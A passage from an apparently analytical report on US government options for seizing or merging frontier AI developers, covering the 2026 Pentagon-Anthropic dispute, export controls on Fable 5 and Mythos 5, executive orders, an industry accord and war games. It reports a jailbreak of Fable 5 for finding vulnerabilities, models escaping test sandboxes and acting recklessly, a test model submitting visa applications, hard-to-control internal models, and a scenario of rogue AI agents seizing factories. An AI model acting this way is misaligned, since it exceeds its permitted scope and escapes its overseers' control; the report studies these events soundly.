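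OpenAI and Anthropic also rent much of their computing power. The main suppliers are Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, according to Redwood Research. A government that seized only the AI developer would get its rental contracts but would still need the cloud providers' cooperation. jhallard estimates that an order could put existing computers to a new use within weeks.

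### The OpenAI revolt and the Google merger

OpenAI's employees showed how quickly staff can organise. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and most employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

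Microsoft already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology and ran its computers, but it still wanted the people. The revolt is weaker evidence about how many employees would have left. They had a specific demand that the board could meet and a rich company ready to hire them. They also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A government could threaten any company that tried to hire staff away from its project, and researchers might be more reluctant to defy a president during a war than an unpopular board.

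Google's merger of its own laboratories gives a rough idea of how long integration takes. On 20 April 2023 it announced that Google Brain, its American research group, would join DeepMind, the London laboratory it had owned since 2014, under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Google released the first Gemini models on 6 December, 230 days after the announcement, and the largest version on 8 February 2024, 294 days after the announcement. Google reported that the largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most tests, but by then GPT-4 was almost eleven months old.

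Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind was unusually easy. Both teams already had the same owner and used Google's chips, nobody needed a security clearance, and managers did not have to wait for a court. Merging OpenAI with Anthropic would take more legal and technical work, and some Anthropic employees had left OpenAI because they disagreed with how it was run. Eight to ten months is therefore probably optimistic for a government that wants a competitive new model. Officials could gain effective control over training sooner, since much of Google's time went into developing and testing Gemini, which would have taken months even without a merger.

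### What could make integration easier

War could change the attitudes that make a peacetime takeover difficult. Researchers who object to military work might accept it after an attack, as many scientists did during the Second World War. jhallard describes the leading researchers as people who often care more about a mission than about another million dollars. Such people would keep working if they believed in the government's mission.

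Paying researchers generously to stay would cost little compared with the companies themselves. Giving 1,000 essential researchers $10 million each would cost $10 billion, less than 1 per cent of the $1.4 trillion estimate above. Ordinary civil service pay scales would not allow this, but a private contractor could run the project, as one does at Livermore. Meta's disappointing results are less relevant here because Meta was trying to assemble a new team, whereas the government would be paying existing teams to stay together. It might still lose researchers who objected on principle.

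A voluntary consortium would face the fewest obstacles. Each company could keep its own staff, code and offices while sharing security measures and pooling some of its chips for one large training run. The wartime rubber companies cooperated on similar terms, though their agreements on sharing know-how took months. A consortium under section 708 would not require a seizure or $1.4 trillion, and the president could seek one even if the rest of the Defense Production Act expired. It would still depend on the companies being willing to stay. FEMA's 2020 draft agreement let members withdraw, and the developer with the best model would have the most to lose by sharing it.

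## Orders the US government gave to Anthropic in 2026

The US government restricted the use of Anthropic's models twice in 2026, and both times its orders began to take effect within hours. In February it told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use. In June it restricted two new Anthropic models three days after their release.

### Anthropic's two limits

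American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The most detailed public account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

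That autumn the two sides began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

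Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, began exchanging emails and draft wording on 4 December. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

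### From the deadline to the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social, his social media platform, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But he gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

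Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff's access to Claude, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on an AI service it provides to other agencies. The Treasury cut off access the following week. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told his employees that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

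The formal paperwork came later. Michael's four-page memo on the risk is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) told an appeals court that it received a letter about the designation on 4 March but did not receive the determination until 19 March. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he emailed Amodei that they were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

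### Was Anthropic a security risk?

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He called the company hostile, citing its statements to the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and that the company expected the Pentagon to call and ask for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two limits. At a court hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

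Anthropic answered that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. To update a model, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The court record does not include the executive's name, details of the concern, or which milder measures the Pentagon considered before choosing the designation.

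Anthropic's answer covers sabotage during an operation, but not the harder problem that a developer could train a hidden preference into its next model and tests might miss it. Every AI supplier could do this, however, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's case therefore depends on whether a company that openly refuses contract terms is more likely to sabotage its product secretly. The Pentagon offered little evidence of that, and it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

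### Two rulings on two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin blocked one designation on 26 March, along with Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. On 8 April, the appeals court for the District of Columbia refused to suspend the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about supply chain security. The judges were reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during a war. They described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

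Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had exceeded its powers under the procurement law. She rejected Anthropic's argument based on the 1952 steel seizure case because the company had not shown that the president lacked any constitutional power to tell agencies to stop using a product. A president evidently has more freedom to stop buying from a company than to seize it.

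Michael responded that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). He was right, because Lin's ruling did not cover the designation under the 2018 law. On 25 September the Washington court upheld that designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, and that the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

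The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' military work. When the court ruled, more than three weeks after the September deadline, the Pentagon was still removing Claude, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

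### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While the lawsuits continued, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on cybersecurity. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

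A way of getting around such safeguards is called a jailbreak. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known figure claimed on the social network X on 10 June to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic traces the government's order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

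The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official later confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department. The firm knew of no earlier export control on a particular frontier model. The letter prohibited access by any foreign national, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

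On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two models no longer needed an export licence, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July.

| Interval | Department of War dispute | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Background to order | 85 days after the email negotiations began; 1 day after Amodei's public refusal | 3 days after release; 2 days after the jailbreak claim on X |
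| Order to first effect | Hours, as agencies blocked Claude | Hours, as Anthropic switched off both models |
| Order to full effect | Pentagon still removing Claude after 210 days | Same day |
| Order to written reasons | 3 days to the risk memo; 5 days to the letter | Letter on the day, without details |
| Order to first relief | 27 days, to Lin's temporary block | 14 days, to partial approval of Mythos 5 |
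| Order to main outcome | 181 days, to Lin's final ruling; 210 days, to the appeals ruling | 18 days, to the end of the controls; 19 days, to Fable 5's return |

The June directive took full effect much faster because Anthropic ran the models itself and could turn them off centrally, while the Pentagon had to find and replace Claude in many systems, some of which belonged to contractors. A government would have the same difficulty withdrawing an AI model that it had built into its own work.

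### The dispute over the evidence

The letter gave no details of the government's concern, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The government was probably worried that a jailbreak of Fable 5 would in effect release Mythos 5 to everyone. The two share one underlying model, so only the safeguards stop the public from using Fable 5 to hack as well as Mythos 5 can.

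Anthropic denied that this had happened. It said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight other models could write the same code to exploit the one flaw. The company warned that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would essentially halt all new frontier model releases.

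Comparing Fable 5 with other models makes sense because a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the test itself and wanted its product back on sale. It also tested only the examples in the Amazon report, so a skilled attacker could have taken the technique further. The strongest support for Anthropic comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

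The directive's text, the Amazon report and the government's technical assessment do not appear to be public. Anthropic did not say in its two statements how many of its employees lost access, or whether this slowed its research.

The government got a new safeguard and several commitments from the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. In return for the end of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing,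 and computing power for research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the directive added.

### Stopping a model without taking over its developer

Neither episode gave the government ownership of Anthropic or control over its training. Anthropic's researchers stayed where they were, and no two developers merged. These cases show how quickly a company can obey an order to stop, but they provide almost no evidence of how long integration would take.

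The government came closest to compelling Anthropic to work when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act. According to Lawfare, it had apparently dropped that idea by 27 February in favour of the designation and the ban. OpenAI was willing to supply the Pentagon, so officials had less reason to fight in court over Anthropic's model. Nobody yet knows how long it would take to force a frontier developer to build something it had refused to.

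Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic could have hurt the company far more than losing federal customers. Anthropic relies on cloud companies for computing power, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, the ban would have made those suppliers choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which might have crippled Anthropic without the government seizing it. Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban, and the government told her court that the formal designation covered only purchases for national security systems.

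The June order also worked quickly because Anthropic obeyed it despite objecting. A company that wanted to resist could have asked a court to suspend the order before complying. If a developer had already published a model's weights, an order to stop supplying the model would not remove copies that other people had downloaded.

### Did speed come at the cost of technical review?

In the Pentagon dispute, officials announced their conclusion before they wrote the analysis. The Pentagon's rules require its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. But the assessment in the court record came from Michael, who runs research and engineering, and he dated it three days after Hegseth's post. By August the government had largely abandoned his central claim, that Anthropic might have a "backdoor" into models the military was using. Pentagon staff who tested and installed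 Claude could probably have corrected that mistake before 27 February.

The June directive may have had a similar weakness. When it announced the shutdown, Anthropic said it had confirmed that other models could do what the report described. If the company could make that comparison within hours, the government could probably have made it before sending the letter. Officials also had experts they could ask, since government testers had helped Anthropic examine Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

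There is still a reasonable case for stopping a model before the tests are complete. If Fable 5 really had given hackers the abilities of Mythos 5, even a few days of public access could have done serious harm, whereas the government could end an unnecessary suspension at any time. That argument is weaker for the Pentagon dispute, because Claude had been in military use for about two years and the Pentagon did not think it dangerous enough to remove at once.

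Officials could reverse the June order easily. Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale in 19 days because its staff, computers and model were still in place, and they might not be after a seizure.

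## How Washington answered capability jumps and incidents in 2026

Washington responded to new AI abilities and accidents in 2026 by asking developers for early access to models, incident reports and outside audits. Almost all of these measures were voluntary. None merged developers or gave the government control over training, although President Trump and two senators raised the question of public ownership.

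### Claude Mythos and the June executive order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. It gave access to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and by 2 June had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

Officials reacted within weeks. On 5 May the government announced that several leading developers had agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). A Commerce Department web page naming Google, Microsoft and xAI as new participants soon disappeared. According to the Cairo Review, this suggests that officials were still arguing about how to respond to Mythos.

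On 2 June, less than nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a review process, including a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could help it choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

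There is good evidence that Mythos caused this. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) names it as the model that drove the government's discussions, and says OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber heightened the concern. The order also resembles Anthropic's release of Mythos, which went to trusted partners first. But leading developers were already submitting models to CAISI voluntarily before Mythos, so officials had a policy ready when the problem appeared, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

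The test covers only hacking. A model that greatly sped up AI research but was unremarkable at hacking would not be a covered model, even if it was close to the AIR-10 threshold. Outsiders also had trouble judging the review process. In September a coalition was still urging the White House to publish its framework so that Congress could use it when writing legislation (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

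### Why 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May with technology executives present. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026).

Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that since the previous evening he had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and his own AI adviser, David Sacks. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the three argued a 90-day review would slow American developers in their race with China. Trump gave reporters much the same reason. Semafor reported that the critics also had allies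 on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff.

The review drew opposition even though companies could refuse it. Three months is a long time to hold back a model that competitors may overtake within the year. According to EY, some opponents also expected voluntary reviews to lead to mandatory ones, and thought that companies might suffer for staying out. One industry source told Axios that it was unclear whether a developer could show its model to allied governments during the 90 days.

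Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), so 30 days looks like a compromise. Little else changed, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. The objectors delayed the order by twelve days and cut the longest review by two-thirds.

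The order counts the 30 days from a model's planned release to trusted partners, though many news reports described them as a period before public release. The partner release may come well before the public one, so the government could have more than 30 days to prepare for a public launch.

The order also gave companies less protection from compulsion than it seemed to. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Cairo Review reported that by the summer, several AI executives believed the government expected early access to advanced models and regular consultation before major launches. A company can legally decline such a request, but it now knows officials have other ways to stop its product.

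### The military directive and the war with Iran

On 5 June Trump signed a second directive, a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It directs them to adopt the best models quickly, buy from several suppliers, and make sure that no company can, without permission, disable, weaken or modify an AI system the military depends on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The government would also build more high-security computing facilities and recruit a reserve of outside experts.

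The White House summary does not mention Anthropic, but the memorandum addresses Emil Michael's fear that the company might disable Claude during an operation, so the dispute of February and March probably shaped it. In the summary, the White House also criticises President Biden's policy for making the military dependent on single vendors. In May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks.

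This fits the expectation that officials will replace a company that refuses them if its competitors are willing to supply them instead. Having eight suppliers also makes the next refusal less serious. The memorandum gives the military more control over the systems it uses, but not over how developers train new ones.

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. The government did not publicly seize a developer, take over its chips or combine it with a rival, although in theory war favours a merger more than any other event. Classified arrangements could exist. The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic had begun months before the war, and the White House summary of the June memorandum does not mention Iran.

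The war's only visible effect was on the appeals court that refused in April to suspend one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. The fighting made it harder for a developer to resist the government, but it didn't give officials control of the industry.

Iran was a weak test of the theory because it has no frontier developer. The Pentagon could also already buy American models from willing companies, so pooling those companies' work would have gained the Pentagon little. A war over Taiwan could be very different, because it would threaten the supply of advanced chips and set the United States against its main AI rival.

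### When models left their test environments

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had entered real outside computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

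These incidents were warning shots in the sense used here. They did limited harm but showed that leading companies could not always contain their own experiments.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal safety controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to examine the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord contained no penalties or deadlines, and some companies were already taking some of the promised steps.

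The accord came weeks after the incidents, but they did not necessarily cause it. Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the idea was Zuckerberg's. It came out of a conversation with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud suppliers, did not sign, although their heads, Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos, also had seats at the White House lunch.

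Other pressures were building. Many Americans feared AI, and local opposition to data centres came from both parties. The day before the lunch, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Companies may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules, such as those in a draft bill that two House members had released in June, which would require outside audits and incident reports. The accord adopted the idea of outside audits but did not make them legally binding, though it left open the possibility that its steps might become law later.

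The incidents probably made it easier to gather signatures. Rugaber and colleagues report that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cited the incidents when he questioned the accord's reliance on self-policing. But Zuckerberg had also helped to stop the May order, so the accord may reflect what companies would accept as much as what officials had learned from the summer.

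### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael is one of the vice chairs. By 13 October the task force had told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately. An incident at Anthropic prompted the instruction, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). A State Department spokesman said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications.

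Nobody was hurt, and the episode was much less dramatic than a cyberattack, but it involved the government's own systems, which may help explain the quick response. The task force's leaders warned companies that late reports and inadequate corrections would "not be tolerated". They had no new law to back the warning, but the government had already shown companies what it could do when it used export controls in June.

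The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

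On 3 December, 65 days after the accord, the White House published dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

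The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if no one had yet examined a model.

Events in 2026 partly support the prediction that each incident leaves the government with more lasting authority. Officials gained a task force, early access to some models and the beginnings of a reporting system, but hardly any new legal power. A later president, or a company in financial trouble, could abandon most of these arrangements. Even so, a reporting system could shorten the recognition stage of a future takeover, because officials would know whom to call and what information to request.

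### Stronger models inside the companies

Axios reported on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic held models far more powerful than those they sold, and that both companies had found these models hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer thought the strongest models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

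There is no good evidence that the November report led the White House to set its deadlines. The White House published them nine days after the report, but the accord had no dates, so it already needed to set some.

The report exposes a gap in the June order. A developer can ask officials whether a model still under development is a covered model, but the 30 days of access come before a planned release to trusted partners. If the company never plans to release the model, that period need not begin. The company might still use the model to write code and speed up its own research, and transformative capability could then arrive before officials understood what was happening.

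Outside auditors might close part of this gap if the companies let them examine internal models. A government that relied only on release reviews would see the most advanced work late, and that loss of visibility is one of the triggers that could lead it to demand more control. Starting the review when a company begins using a powerful model internally would be a less drastic remedy.

### Proposals for public ownership

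The June debate about ownership arose more from concerns about money and influence than from an accident. On 5 June Trump told reporters that his team would look into giving the American public a stake in AI companies. According to Buntz, he called this "a partnership with the American public", and senior officials had already held preliminary talks with companies.

OpenAI had been promoting a version of the idea itself. Sam Altman first raised it with the administration in early 2025, and in April 2026 the company published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund". OpenAI would donate shares to the fund, according to Tech Times. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic was not taking part. A company that offers its own shares may hope that a government with money at stake will treat it more kindly, and it probably does not expect a hostile takeover.

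Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would force the largest AI companies to give up half their shares. Sanders argued that AI is built on humanity's shared knowledge and that everyone should benefit from the wealth it creates. Trump, asked about the similarity, said the economic views of his voters and Sanders's "aren't that far apart".

Supporters of public stakes also cite the publicly funded research behind today's models and the government policies that protect American developers. Shares could return some of the profits to taxpayers and give officials influence over how companies use their most powerful systems, though that influence would depend on the shares' voting rights.

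The most far-reaching plan came from Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator), who proposed nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets rejected them. They argue that public laboratories could share their work and stop training rival models at ever larger scales, and they point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. Of the ownership proposals, theirs comes closest to state consolidation because it would replace competition between the two companies with cooperation. But it would also bring salaries into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. The agencies could then lose the researchers who make the companies worth saving, unless private laboratories had also stopped paying high salaries.

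In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer objects to both hard and soft nationalization. He describes markets as a way of discovering which ideas work, and argues that public ownership would leave officials to decide which companies and technical approaches to support. He would instead deal with AI's risks and profits through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. This is a strong argument against putting all research under one authority, especially while nobody knows which approach will succeed. It applies less to a small non-voting stake, which would leave technical choices with the companies.

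Even a small stake could create a conflict of interest, since the government would profit from companies it was supposed to regulate. It might hesitate to halt a dangerous model if doing so would lower the value of its shares. Buntz quotes a LinkedIn post by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, who argues that government ownership would also damage trust in American AI abroad. A company that gives American intelligence agencies early access to its models could also lose trust abroad, though to a lesser degree.

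A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review reads this as early contingency planning, not as an immediate plan. The phrase gives a president no power to seize anything, but it does make the option a little more familiar. A developed plan could save months if a crisis created the political will to use it.

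### Why the developers stayed separate

| Event | What the government did next | Time between them | Evidence that the event was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos announced, April | Executive order, 2 June | Less than nine weeks | Strong |
| Order to stop using Claude, 27 February | Military memorandum, 5 June | 98 days | Moderate, from its contents |
| War with Iran, from 28 February | No public step towards a takeover | None to measure | None |
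| Testing incidents, disclosed July to September | Accord, 29 September | Two to three months from the first disclosures | Weak, with several other pressures |
| Visa applications by a test model | Instruction to report rogue behaviour, by 13 October | Unclear | Strong |
| Report on stronger internal models, 24 November | Deadlines for the accord, 3 December | 9 days | Weak, since the accord already lacked dates |

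None of these steps reduced the number of frontier developers. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies spread its business more widely rather than concentrating it. Audits and reviews could eventually favour large companies, which can more easily afford them, but the accord's signatories were still competing with one another in December.

The record supports the prediction that accidents and capability jumps at home lead to testing and release controls. The other half of the prediction concerns a foreign breakthrough that makes American developers look slow. None occurred in 2026, so that half is untested. On the day of the accord, Trump said the United States was "leading by a lot".

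That belief helps explain the whole pattern. In May, competition with China was the main argument for a shorter review, because officials thought the American companies were ahead and did not want to slow them down. If a Chinese developer took the lead, the same competition could become an argument for combining those companies' chips and researchers.

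## War games and written scenarios

A war game can simulate a crisis that has not happened, such as a Chinese developer overtaking the American ones. Players take the roles of officials or executives, hear about an invented event and decide what to do. In a written scenario, the writers make those decisions for every character.

### Officials with two hours to decide

In RAND's exercises, ten to 16 people play the senior national security officials who advise the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players discuss courses of action that their imaginary staff have prepared, and make a recommendation. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they try again. A session takes two hours and requires no preparation. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than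 1,400 player hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

One of the nine scenarios is about a race with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of it. Players first learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

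Players had trouble judging whether either claim was true. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy rules, and they looked for ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive measures that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

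RAND's summary does not highlight merging the American developers as a response. This is weak evidence against the prediction that foreign breakthroughs lead to pooled projects. But in the game, China had only started a programme, and an American company seemed to have won already. A fairer test would be a game in which a Chinese model beats every American one.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about an AI disaster instead. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that AI agents under nobody's control carried it out, and that the agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories. RAND ran this scenario four times from spring 2025, with 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest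 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session had a single official among 12 players, while another had 11 players, all of them officials.

Players wanted to shut down infected machines, isolate data centres and open a back channel to Beijing. Many noted that most people who understand AI models work in the private sector, so the government might need to partner with the laboratories. The report doesn't mention anyone proposing to take over a developer. In every session, at least some players wanted AI development to continue, because they expected to need AI to defend against later attacks.

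The players struggled most to decide whom to blame for the attack. They saw it as an act of war if China had launched it, but wanted China's help at once if a rogue AI was responsible. They could not prepare for both, and a president choosing between a merger and a pause would face the same problem.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, gathered 119 participants over ten sessions. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, neither of which requires the government to own a model.

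### Intelligence Rising

No player represents the companies in RAND's exercises. In Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game, players represent governments, such as the United States and China, and developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. A government player who wants to take over a company therefore has to deal with another player who may not want to give it up.

The game grew out of two years of looser role-play, which *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes. Players acted as they thought their assigned actor would. Their options included launching research projects and regulating AI products, data or talent. The facilitator decided what happened next, so the results depended heavily on that person's view of the world. The organisers tried to correct for this by keeping up with research on AI and AI strategy.

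Facilitators who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years noticed that races between players tended to make the world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. These observations are the facilitators' recollections from many different games. They are useful for spotting what can go wrong, but they don't show how often governments merged developers or when in the game they typically did so.

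### The sequence in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a date for each step, which makes its scenario easier to check. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. Manuel reposted the first half, which runs to September 2027, on the Effective Altruism Forum.

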